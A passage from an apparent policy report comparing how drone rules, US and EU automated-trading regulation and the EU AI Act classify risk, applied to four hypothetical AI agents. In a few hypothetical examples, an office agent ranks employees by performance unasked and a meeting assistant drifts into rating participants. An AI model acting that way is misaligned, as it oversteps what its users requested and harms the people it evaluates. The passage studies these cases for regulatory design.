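| Advice-only | Open | It meets every limit, although its advice could kill |
| Payment | Specific | It handles sums above the cap, whoever presses the button |

The advice-only agent is like a light drone with a camera, because the limits don't measure the harm either could do. A regulator could add a test for medical use, as the EU did for cameras. A rule that someone must be able to intervene would be no more effective for the payment agent than for an automatic drone whose pilot is looking at a phone.

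SORA's numerical targets would be harder to copy. Aviation authorities can count deaths per flight hour, and EASA chose fatal injuries as its measure partly because nearly all of them are reported. Agents can cause many kinds of harm, and some victims of the 2026 break-ins didn't notice they had been broken into. A version of SORA for agents would need years of incident data before its risk classes were reliable.

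The weight limit has no close equivalent in software. A police officer can check a drone's weight with a kitchen scale, and that weight stays the same unless someone attaches something to the drone, whereas an agent's permissions can change in seconds. Even for weight, EASA's new proposals allow a manufacturing tolerance of 3% for the lightest classes, or 7.5 grams on a 250-gram drone.

A drone's software changes more easily than its weight. In January 2025 DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. Drones already in use could then enter places that their software had previously blocked, though their weight, and therefore their legal class, had not changed.

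Regulators could make an agent's limits more stable by having someone other than its operator enforce them. If a bank set the shopping agent's monthly spending cap, for example, the agent's maker couldn't raise it with a software update.

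## Automated trading rules in the United States and Europe

Financial regulators have years of experience with software that buys and sells shares, bonds and futures with little or no human help. A faulty trading program can do a lot of damage before anyone stops it. A dissent printed in the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) describes the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when the prices of many US shares and stock-index futures plunged and recovered within a very short time. Two years later, a coding error cost the securities firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

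The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees US markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. It spent years on a detailed plan for regulating trading programs, then abandoned it for three general principles. The European Union wrote a broad definition of algorithmic trading into law, added a numerical test for the fastest traders, and has kept both.

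### Regulation AT

The CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in December 2015. By then nearly all futures trading on exchanges was electronic, and many firms that used computer programs to trade their own money had never had to register with the agency.

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), a supplement to the proposal, describes the original plan. Trading counted as algorithmic if a computer made any decision about an order, such as what to trade, when, at what price or in what quantity. The only exception was for orders in which a person had typed every detail, leaving the software no discretion. A firm that was not already registered would have had to register if it traded algorithmically for itself and had "direct electronic access", meaning its orders reached the exchange without first going through a separate clearing firm.

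Covered firms would have to put automatic limits on their orders, test and monitor their programs, report to exchanges every year and keep their source code available for inspection. The agency expected the rules to cover at most about 420 firms, roughly 100 of which would be registering for the first time.

Several trade groups and exchanges thought the rules could cover thousands of firms. The Managed Funds Association calculated that if only half of the registered fund operators and trading advisers used a program to execute trades, the rules would cover at least 1,270 of them. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, pointed to the definition of direct access. Orders often pass through risk software that a clearing firm controls but another company owns. If officials decided that these orders bypassed the clearing firm, the definition would cover thousands of firms. Although the test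 sounded technical, the regulator's and the industry's estimates of how many firms it covered differed by about a factor of ten.

Some firms also wanted an exemption for order routers, programs that choose which exchange an order goes to. The agency refused, reasoning that a router can disrupt a market about as badly as other automated systems and that an exemption would complicate the rules.

### A threshold of 20,000 contracts a day

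In November 2016 the CFTC tried to limit the rules to large traders by adding a volume test. A firm would work out its status as follows:

1. It adds up all the contracts it traded electronically on US futures exchanges from January to June, or from July to December, whether for itself or for customers.
2. It adds the contracts of any company that controls it, that it controls, or that has the same owner.
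3. It divides the total by the number of trading days in the half-year.
4. If the result is at least 20,000 and the firm meets the other conditions, it must register within 30 days and meet all the requirements within 90.

A firm could leave the regime after two consecutive half-years below the threshold. The agency estimated that the regime would cover about 120 firms, about 50 of them new registrants, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2017).

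The test was easy to apply, since firms could calculate their own averages and officials could check them against exchange records. But volume is only a proxy for danger. Participants in a public discussion of the plan objected that even a small trader's program could harm the market. An average can also hide bursts of activity. If a firm trades 200,000 contracts on each of ten days in a half-year of 125 trading days, and nothing on the others, it averages 16,000 a day, which is below the threshold of 20,000. The agency asked for comments on whether to count only the days on which a firm traded.

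It also called for brokers to apply risk controls to electronic orders from firms outside the regime, so the threshold decided only which firms had the heavier duties. A regulator could similarly require banks or software platforms to apply basic limits to all AI agents, and reserve registration and testing for a few.

Participants also warned that firms would rearrange their trading to stay below the threshold. The agency responded by counting related companies together and banning trading through several entities "for the purpose of evading" registration. Its examples of evasion were a group of shell companies that each stay under the threshold, and a firm that stops trading halfway through the year and continues through a new company. Neither measure would stop a firm from cutting its trading from 21,000 contracts a day to 19,000. There would be little reason to stop it, since the firm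 would have reduced the quantity the agency cared about, as DJI did with its 249-gram drone.

### The dispute over source code

The 2015 proposal would have let officials inspect firms' source code under ordinary record-keeping rules, without a subpoena. Firms objected that the code was confidential and valuable. The CFTC replied that it had never intended to collect everyone's code in one place. In 2016 it offered a compromise under which officials would need either a subpoena or a "special call", an order that the commissioners would have to approve.

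Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo voted against the supplement. He called the special call an "end-run-around the subpoena process" that deprived code owners of their legal rights. He argued that it wouldn't be faster, because both procedures required a commission vote. He also doubted that the government could keep the code safe, citing the theft of 21.5 million personnel records from another federal agency. If officials had to see code, he suggested, they could read it on the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection.

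Giancarlo also objected that many trading firms use software from outside suppliers, and the supplement made each firm responsible for handing over code it didn't control. Suppliers had already said they would refuse. A business that runs an AI agent on another company's model would be in the same position, and the problem would be worse for it than for a trading firm.

The code might not reveal much. Some firms told the agency that it needed log files to understand how a trading program had behaved. Logs matter even more for an agent built on a language model, because the surrounding program can be short and most of the behaviour comes from the model. A log of the agent's tool requests would be more useful to an inspector than the code, and the agent's owner would probably be more willing to share it.

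### Three principles instead

In June 2020 the CFTC voted 3–2 to withdraw Regulation AT. It specifically rejected three of the regulation's features: requiring firms that hold no customer money to register because of how they trade, obtaining source code without a subpoena, and prescribing particular risk controls.

Heath Tarbert, the chairman, thought the proposal also wrongly assumed that automated trading is inherently riskier than other electronic trading, since a person who types an extra zero can disrupt a market too. He added that the proposal would have locked in a list of controls drawn up in 2015, while futures volumes had since grown by more than half. In his view, exchanges understood the risks better than the agency did and needed room to adapt. Another commissioner, Brian Quintenz, argued that exchanges and trading firms already had good commercial reasons to prevent disruptions.

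The replacement, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), places its duties on exchanges. An exchange must have rules for its traders that prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions caused by electronic trading. It must also put risk controls on all electronic orders and tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. An exchange can comply by adopting measures "reasonably designed" to meet these aims, and the CFTC gave exchanges 180 days to do so.

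The principles do not require anyone to decide which traders are algorithmic, a problem that Regulation AT never solved. They also suit a market with few exchanges, because Kaplow's argument about frequency favours a standard when there are few parties to supervise.

Rostin Behnam, who voted against both the withdrawal and the new principles, complained in his dissent that the CFTC had not defined "market disruption", "system anomaly" or "reasonably designed". He thought the principles required nothing new of exchanges while giving the agency a "blank check" to reinterpret them after the next accident. An exchange couldn't know beforehand what would count as reasonable. Behnam also disputed the contrast with Regulation AT, which all the commissioners had supported when it first came out and the agency itself had described as principles-based.

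Dan Berkovitz, the other dissenter, supported seeking comment on the new principles but wanted to keep working on the old proposal. He pointed out that a rule already required exchanges to have controls against market disruptions. He reasoned that if the agency now needed to clarify that general duty, it had not been detailed enough, and he was not yet convinced that the new principles were.

### Europe's definition of algorithmic trading

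MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has applied since 2018. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically determines individual order parameters, such as timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". The definition excludes systems that only route orders to exchanges, confirm them or process completed trades.

A more detailed regulation, quoted in the European Securities and Markets Authority's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021), removes most of the doubt about what "limited" human intervention means, which could otherwise read as an open standard. Human intervention counts as limited or absent if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order. An inspector therefore doesn't need to measure how closely anyone supervises the program.

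ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) counts trading as algorithmic even if a trader must authorise orders before they go to an exchange, because a computer has still determined part of the order. Only trading in which people set every parameter falls outside the definition. The EU's position is therefore very close to Regulation AT's exception for orders typed in by hand.

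The EU's definition of algorithmic trading excludes a program that only tells a trader about an investment opportunity, provided that no algorithm executes the trade. It also excludes simple routers but covers "smart" routers, which determine something besides the order's destination. According to the briefing, a program that automatically moves the unfilled part of an order between exchanges as prices change also counts as algorithmic trading. Because the EU exempted only some routers, it has to explain which ones qualify, which is roughly the complication the CFTC had hoped to avoid.

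A firm that trades algorithmically must notify regulators, test its programs before use and after every material change, and assess its own compliance each year. It must also set limits that traders can't override, called "hard blocks", on the price, size and number of orders. How much testing it needs depends on the nature, scale and complexity of its business. The rules use a fairly bright line to determine which firms are covered and an open standard to adjust some of their obligations.

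### Counting messages per second

High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that meets three conditions. The firm must use infrastructure designed to reduce delays, such as a computer placed next to the exchange's own. Its system must handle individual orders without human intervention. The system must also send many messages, meaning orders, quotes and cancellations.

The ESMA review gives the limits: an average of at least two messages per second in any one financial instrument on an exchange, or at least four per second across all instruments there. Firms count only messages about instruments that trade in a liquid market, and only those sent when trading for themselves. On an exchange open for eight and a half hours, or 30,600 seconds, the results might look like this:

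| Messages a firm sends per day | Average per second | High message rate? |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 in one share | 2.3 in that share | Yes, above 2 |
| 20,000 in each of seven shares | 0.7 in each share, 4.6 in total | Yes, above 4 |
| 10,000 in each of ten shares, on each of three exchanges | 0.3 in each share, 3.3 per exchange | No, although the firm sends 9.8 overall |

The last firm sends more than twice as many messages as the second but stays below the limits because they apply to each exchange separately. A firm could also lower its rate by sending fewer updates, which would at least put less strain on the exchange's computers.

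The EU considered a test that would have been easier to game. It would have classified firms by the median time their orders stayed open before the firm changed or cancelled them. One objection listed by the trade association FIA (2015) is that a firm could raise its median by adding orders that it left open for longer. Those orders would change the firm's status without making its fast trading any safer.

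### What happened in practice

Regulators in 18 countries told ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, that 246 firms based there had notified them of algorithmic trading. On the largest exchanges, typically 42% to 60% of members had done so, compared with less than 10% on some regional ones. High-frequency trading made up about 60% of share trading by value but hardly any bond trading, partly because the test for high-frequency trading excludes illiquid instruments.

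The numerical test had little effect on who needed a licence. Its main legal consequence is that a firm that meets the test while trading only for itself loses an exemption and must become an authorised investment firm, but no regulator had authorised a firm for that reason alone. Firms that trade so fast are normally members of an exchange or have direct access to one, and either was already enough to require authorisation. They therefore had little reason to manipulate their message rates, and the review's discussion of the test mentions no firm that did.

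Many of the firms and associations that ESMA consulted still thought the test caught too many traders. Some wanted to exclude firms that hedge their customers' business or continuously offer to buy and sell. A couple of others wanted to extend the test to trading on behalf of clients, arguing that fast technology is no safer when used for someone else. Some wanted regulators to adjust the limits regularly, while others said that changing limits would leave firms unsure of their status. About half the respondents were broadly satisfied, and ESMA recommended no change.

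The rules on direct access depended more on corporate arrangements. A firm that trades for itself using an exchange member's trading code needs authorisation, but a firm that gets the same access through one of the member's clients does not, because it usually doesn't hold the code. Firms from outside the EU were also exempt, although they posed similar risks. ESMA proposed no longer requiring authorisation from firms that needed it only because of direct access, because the member providing the access already had to monitor their trading and the cost of a full licence outweighed its benefits.

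The definition of algorithmic trading also didn't cover banks and other firms that use programs to trade with clients outside an exchange. ESMA wanted to extend some of the duties to these firms, but most of the large dealers who responded objected that their mistakes would harm only themselves.

The Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA publishes MiFID II review report on algorithmic trading* (2021) reports that the review found no fundamental problems overall. But by 2026 the definition of algorithmic trading had become less useful for singling out risky firms. The ESMA briefing describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception. It also encourages firms that don't use algorithms to consider adopting similar controls on their orders. This brings the EU closer to the US principles, under which every electronic order needs a risk control, whether a person or a program produced it.

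### Limits of the comparison

Regulation AT never took effect, so nobody knows whether its volume test would have caught the right 120 firms or how many would have fallen below it. Accidents have happened under both the US and EU systems, so they don't show which works better either. In September and October 2019, before the US principles existed, the volume of data from trading in one interest-rate future rose tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties and cut off repeat offenders. Behnam believed mandatory controls could have prevented the episode. But the EU had mandatory controls when prices on Nordic exchanges crashed in 2022. A later review found that most firms had built such controls into their trading, though their practices differed and weren't always robust.

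In the US, one federal agency deals directly with the futures exchanges, while in the EU, national authorities apply a common law and have interpreted it differently. ESMA (2026) published its non-binding briefing partly to reduce those differences. Some of the EU's detailed wording may therefore be there more to coordinate many supervisors than to measure risk better.

The most important difference between automated trading and AI agents is that trading has an exchange, which sees every order, can disconnect a trader in moments and loses business if its market breaks down. A regulator could copy the US approach for agents that spend money, with banks and card companies taking the exchange's role, but coding agents have no such gatekeeper.

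### AI in trading

MiFID II does not specifically address AI, and ESMA's 2026 briefing mostly applies existing duties to it. Firms should cover their use of AI in the annual self-assessment. They must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the AI systems work. In *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS doubts that many AI tools can be explained this way.

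The briefing also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. This is a danger for agents because their makers may change the underlying model several times a year.

The briefing's pages on AI don't discuss agents separately, unlike some guidance for banks, such as Singapore's. But they help clarify who is responsible when several companies share a task, a question that agents make harder. If a bank's own program places an order that another company's program generated, ESMA treats the firm executing the order as an algorithmic trader. A firm that buys its software from a supplier also remains fully responsible for it. CMS finds it unclear how the first rule would work in practice, but together the rules make it harder for a firm to escape its duties by splitting up the work.

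Agents could also undermine a distinction in Regulation AT. The 2016 supplement did not count an order as direct access if an unconnected person had sent it to a broker orally or in writing, including by email or chat. The CFTC specified that a natural person had to write each message. An AI agent can now write a convincing email to a broker, who may be unable to tell that no person wrote it.

### The shopping agent and the payment agent

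Under a test modelled on the EU definition, the shopping agent would count as executing transactions algorithmically if it chose the product, the quantity or the time of purchase, even if it had a 50-euro cap and asked its owner to press "confirm". The test would therefore be as over-inclusive here as a plain transaction test, although duties scaled to the agent's size could reduce the effect.

A volume test would exempt a single shopping agent. But the CFTC's version counted trading for customers and combined related companies, so a similar test for agents might use the operator's total orders. A company running a million shopping agents that each place an order every ten days would handle 100,000 orders a day. Counting them together makes sense because one faulty update could make all the agents order the wrong thing.

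The payment agent shows why the EU's reading of "limited or no human intervention" is useful. Under that reading, an inspector would ask who chose the payee, the amount and the date of each transfer. If the agent chose any of them, it would be in the strict tier, even if an employee checked and approved every transfer.

The drawback is that a firm with an attentive reviewer gets no credit for the review. Some cases would also be borderline. An agent that copies the amount and bank details from an invoice an employee has already checked, then sends the payment on the due date, resembles a simple router, which only passes on what others have decided. But if the agent picks the bank details from two conflicting emails, it has determined who gets the money.

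MiFID II uses a different phrase for high-frequency trading, where the system must act "without human intervention for individual trades or orders". Under that wording, the payment agent might well fall outside the stricter class if a person approved each transfer. The difference hardly matters in trading, since nobody can approve two orders a second all day. In a law for slower agents, the choice of phrase could determine whether adding an approval button changes an agent's tier.

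| Test, applied by analogy | Shopping agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU definition of algorithmic trading | Covered | Covered if it chooses the payee, amount or date |
| EU high-frequency test | Too slow | Too slow, and a person approves each transfer |
| Regulation AT's 2015 definition | Covered unless a person enters every detail | Covered unless a person enters every detail |
| 2016 volume test | Depends on whether the operator's agents count together | Depends on whether the operator's agents count together |
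| 2020 principles | No classification; the bank or shop must control its orders | No classification; the bank must control its transfers |

The EU's rules for traders also offer a model for a better approval button. Besides hard blocks, ESMA recommends "soft blocks", warnings that a trader can override only by taking an active step, such as re-entering the order's details. An employee who had to retype the amount and the last digits of the account number would at least have to look at them. For large transfers, the bank could set a hard limit that the employee can't override. ESMA adds that traders shouldn't be able to get around such a limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. The shopping agent's 50-euro cap can be evaded in the same way.

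## The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU's trading rules cover any program that decides part of an order, whatever the order is for, but the AI Act sorts AI systems, including agents, mainly by the use their makers intend. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore in the strict tier even if it can only write a list, while the Act may place almost no requirements on an agent that can delete a company's servers.

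### Four levels of risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The dates in the table include changes made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026.

| Level | Examples | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Ban | February 2025 (December 2026 for "nudification" apps) |
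| High risk | Sorting CVs, scoring exams, credit scoring | Risk management, logging, human oversight and other duties | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, AI-generated images | People must be able to tell that AI is involved | August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Almost none | |

The bans cover nine practices, few of which are very relevant to ordinary business agents. The transparency duties, one level below high risk, affect far more agents. Piñeiro (2026) explains in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that these duties help people recognise when they are dealing with an AI system.

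Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe in detail. The first is based on product safety law and applies when the system is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second is based on Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections.

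A system used in one of these areas can be high-risk only if its specific use is listed. For example, the European Commission explains that the list includes scoring a person's creditworthiness but doesn't cover an agent that scores companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets.

The list applies to a system's "intended purpose", which the provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market) states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider can therefore classify an agent before anyone has run it, and an inspector can start with those documents. In Kaplow's terms the list is a rule, because firms can read it before they build anything. The rule is complex enough that the Commission's draft guidance on Annex III alone runs to nearly 150 pages.

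### The Article 6(3) exemption

Some systems have a listed use but perform only a minor task. For instance, a program that files university applications by year of entry is part of the admissions process but doesn't decide who gets in. Article 6(3) lets providers take such systems out of the high-risk class if they pose no "significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026).

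The system must also meet at least one of four conditions. The European Commission gives examples on both sides of each:

| The system's task | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by grade level | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different decision |
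| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding anomalies in a teacher's grading | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

"Significant risk" on its own would be a very open standard. The Commission narrows it by treating the four conditions as exhaustive, with no separate assessment of how much harm the system could do. The maker of an agent that ranks applicants for Saturday jobs in bakeries therefore can't get an exemption by arguing that it could do little harm.

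But the conditions themselves require judgement, because officials have to decide how narrow a procedural task must be and when an improvement becomes a revision. The Commission also tells them to read the conditions in light of the phrase about materially influencing decisions, so the open standard still affects the outcome. For example, an agent might condense each ten-page application for housing benefit to half a page. It recommends nothing, which favours an exemption, but it chooses which facts the official sees and so may influence the decision.

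A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the exemption's conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Simply sorting people by age or height doesn't necessarily count. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions could meet the third condition, but it can't be exempt because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Most agents that screen CVs wouldn't be exempt either, because they evaluate applicants.

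Article 6 therefore combines a list of high-risk uses with an open standard for exempting some systems on that list, but systems that profile people cannot be exempted.

### Self-assessment and the public register

A provider can decide that its system is exempt without official approval. It documents its reasons before release and registers the system in an EU database, and none of the Act's high-risk duties then apply. According to the European Commission, national authorities can request the provider's assessment, re-examine the classification and order corrections. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to get around the rules.

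An exemption takes effect once the provider completes its paperwork, but providers of models above the 10^25 threshold must meet the strict duties until the Commission accepts their arguments.

Self-assessment makes classification cheap but gives firms with hazardous agents a reason to falsely claim that their agents are not high-risk. In the earlier cost example, the fee for an independent review deterred such firms from trying to escape 20,000 euros of duties. Suppose instead that firms assess themselves, and that authorities check one claim in twenty and catch every false one they check. A false claim then saves the firm 19,000 euros on average before any fine, so the fine would have to exceed 380,000 euros to make false claims unprofitable on average. The Act allows much larger fines, but a provider can always say that it honestly misread "narrow procedural task".

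Outsiders can use the database to spot doubtful claims. The Commission had proposed ending the registration requirement for exempted systems, but legislators kept it and reduced the information providers must supply. The Digital Omnibus, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), still describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

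However, providers no longer have to publish a short summary of their grounds for the exemption or list the countries where the system is available. A rejected job applicant might learn from the database that the provider says the employer's software performs only a "preparatory task", but not why. Authorities can still request the full assessment.

### A trial on 106 systems

Before legislators settled the final text, appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies. Its 2023 study, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, rated 18% of them high-risk and 42% not high-risk, with the other 40% unclear. The high-risk share could therefore be from 18% to 58%, while the Commission had expected 5% to 15% in its impact assessment. Many of the unclear cases involved critical infrastructure,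 employment, law enforcement or product safety.

The study resembles the trial Diver suggested for draft rules, and the draft Act did badly. People who had studied the law closely couldn't classify two in five systems, although Schuett considered definitions based on application precise. This uncertainty would also have been expensive, because if the makers of all the unclear systems had complied to be safe, strict duties would have applied to more than twice as many systems as the 18% that clearly had to carry them.

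The sample was not representative of all AI systems, and few of the 106 would have been agents in today's sense. The final Act also has the four conditions and the profiling exception, and the many examples in the Commission's guidelines should settle some of the unclear cases. Repeating the exercise with agents would show whether the guidelines have reduced the 40% share of unclear cases. It would cost very little compared with the duties that depend on the classification.

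### The case for sorting by use

Most agents have the same basic design, a language model that calls tools. Nannini and colleagues place an agent that screens CVs in the Act's high-risk class, but one that finds and summarises documents has mainly transparency duties. An agent that summarises meetings would normally be treated like the document agent. All three read and write text, so a capability test would have trouble distinguishing them. The CV agent is more dangerous because its output affects whether someone gets a job, and it can discriminate against applicants without sending email or spending money.

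Because the Act sorts systems by use, a provider also can't avoid high-risk status just by requiring someone to approve the results. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change a system's purpose. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. The amount of human involvement affects classification only as evidence about the system's task, for example that it is merely preparatory.

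Uses also change more slowly than technology. Nannini and colleagues explain that legislators regulated AI systems rather than particular designs so they wouldn't have to keep updating their definitions. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before today's agents existed, and its basic definition of an AI system still covers them. By contrast, the US had to rewrite its first limits on chip exports after a year.

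But a list of uses covers only those that somebody thought to include. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas. Those areas do not include general software development or paying a company's bills. The list can therefore be under-inclusive, as with an agent that can delete a company's servers, as well as over-inclusive, as with the Saturday-job agent.

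### Agents without a single purpose

The EU AI Act classifies a system's risk by its purpose, which is difficult for agents because the same browser agent might book a hotel and shortlist job applicants. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) traces this difficulty to the Act's roots in product safety law. General-purpose models have no fixed purpose, so legislators wrote separate rules for them. But Hacker and Holweg argue that agents add tools, connections to other software and a working context to a model, and must therefore meet the rules for AI systems, which depend on purpose.

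The European Commission proposes to treat a general-purpose agent as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses. If the provider presents the agent as suitable for almost anything, the agent's intended purpose includes the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, particularly those that are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising or examples promote it.

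A provider can still avoid the strict tier by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its documents. The agent needn't change, so it may still rank job applicants if a customer asks. An exclusion that appears only in the documents is therefore a form of gaming. The exclusion would do some good if the provider also trained the agent to refuse such requests.

A customer who ignores a provider's exclusion of high-risk uses may have to take over the provider's duties. Under Article 25, this happens when someone changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A ten-person recruitment agency that uses a general agent to shortlist applicants could then face requirements written for software companies. The original provider would no longer have those duties. It would normally have to supply the agency with documents and technical access, but not if it had clearly specified that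 its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

That may put the duties on the firm least able to meet them. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use the models, while users know the use but may not know the limitations. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but have regulation take more account of what each company in the supply chain knows and controls.

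The Omnibus treats some general-purpose systems more strictly. Its new ban on "nudification" covers systems built for that purpose and those whose capabilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The provider has to prevent the use, not just prohibit it in its terms. With a similar test for high-risk uses, an inspector could check in an afternoon whether a general agent refuses in practice to rank job applicants. However, some users would find ways around the refusals, and officials would have to decide how good a safeguard must be to count as adequate.

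### Teams of agents and changing behaviour

Splitting a high-risk agent into several narrow ones shouldn't get it into a lighter tier. Suppose one agent extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third invites the best matches to interview. The first might qualify for an exemption on its own, but the European Commission would assess all three as one system because together they influence who gets the job. Alhindi applied the same remedy to the Rule of Two.

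Developers often have honest reasons for splitting up the work. Hacker and Holweg explain that narrow agents cost less to build and test and are easier to reuse. The Commission's approach depends on what the combined system is for, so an inspector doesn't have to work out whether a firm was trying to evade the law.

The draft wording is inconsistent, though. One paragraph covers linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose, while another appears to deny the exemption to any system that is part of an agentic system. A tool that only detects duplicate files might qualify for the exemption under the first paragraph but not the second. The guidelines allow exemptions for functions that are "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system, but few functions may meet that condition in a team of agents that constantly exchange text.

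Purpose is also harder to identify when an agent chooses its own methods. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the user, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent. For example, a manager might ask an office agent to fill 20 places on a popular training course. The agent might decide to rank 60 employees by past performance, which the provider never intended and the manager never asked for. Evaluating workers' performance is one of the uses listed in Annex III.

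An agent's behaviour can also drift over months of use. A meeting assistant that remembers its users' preferences might learn that a manager likes to know who contributed least, and begin rating each participant in its summaries. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift. They see no clear boundary between adaptation the provider anticipated and a "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change big enough to require a new assessment. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

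This conclusion might keep unreliable agents out of hiring and lending. It also gives providers a stronger reason to argue that their agents aren't high-risk.

Gardhouse and colleagues object to the Act's underlying assumptions that AI systems are products with clear boundaries, stable risks and well-defined human roles. These assumptions may suit an exam-scoring program, but they fit less well when an agent acquires new tools or hands work to other agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional checks don't give regulators what they need to oversee agents effectively and intervene when necessary.

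Several of these researchers want to pay more attention to what agents do. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and everyone it affects. Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" system that would authorise tasks in stages according to their operational risk, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. They intend both for contract law, but the traffic light resembles a permission ladder, and the list would be a bright line. Either could work alongside the Act's list of uses.

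### After the Digital Omnibus

Nobody knows how well Article 6 works in practice, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council postponed the duties for those uses to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Both institutions cited delays in setting up national authorities and in writing the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance.

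The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin in December 2027, and new copies of the same type and model, are exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to release agents before that date and to describe later changes as minor. If regulators count a new underlying model as a significant change, the exemption may be short for a company that replaces its agent's model every few months. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

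The Omnibus also narrowed the product route. For example, a component used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amended law mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the technologies an outside assessment body is qualified to examine. It does not define agents or give them their own tier.

The classification guidelines still matter in the years before any court rules on Article 6. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, expects national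 authorities to use them as a starting point, so a provider that disagrees with them will need well-documented reasons.

### The four test agents

The Act's results are close to the reverse of those from the capability tests:

| Agent | High-risk under Article 6? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | No | Annex III doesn't list consumer purchases |
| Coding | Usually not | General software work isn't listed, though safety components of critical infrastructure are |
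| Advice-only | Probably | Software that recommends doses for patients is likely to be a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Payment | No | Paying a company's suppliers isn't listed |

The Act's list leaves out the shopping agent and so avoids the over-inclusion that a transaction test would cause. But the agent would stay outside the high-risk class even without its 50-euro cap, or if one company ran a million copies. The Act's other duties might still require the provider to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI.

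The coding agent is a more serious omission. Nannini and colleagues list transparency duties for such agents, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may apply if their code goes into digital products. They also report that a draft cybersecurity standard lists open-ended code execution as a risk. But that standard is meant for high-risk systems, and a coding agent in an ordinary company network usually isn't one. It would be if the provider intended it as a safety component in, for example, an electricity grid.

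Sorting by use helps most with the advice-only agent. It has no tool that can change anything, but medical device law puts it in the strict tier because of what its advice is for. Its provider might try to call it a general reference work, but that would be hard to defend for a product that looks up a patient's weight and recommends a dose. Medical device law already applies to it, but the high-risk duties won't until August 2028.

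The approval button doesn't change the payment agent's classification. If a city used the same software to decide who should receive housing benefit, the system would be high-risk even if an employee approved every decision. When the agent pays suppliers, it stays in a light tier whether or not anyone reviews the transfers, although paying one fraudulent invoice could ruin a small firm.

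## China's tiers by decision and by sector

China's first policy document on AI agents sorts an agent's individual decisions by who may make them, whereas the EU AI Act classifies a whole system by its intended use. The Chinese document also calls for filing, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission (the planning authority) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents on 8 May 2026. Less than seven months earlier, the *Lexicon* (2025) from Stanford University's DigiChina had described agent-specific regulation in China as "nascent".

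### What the Opinions contain

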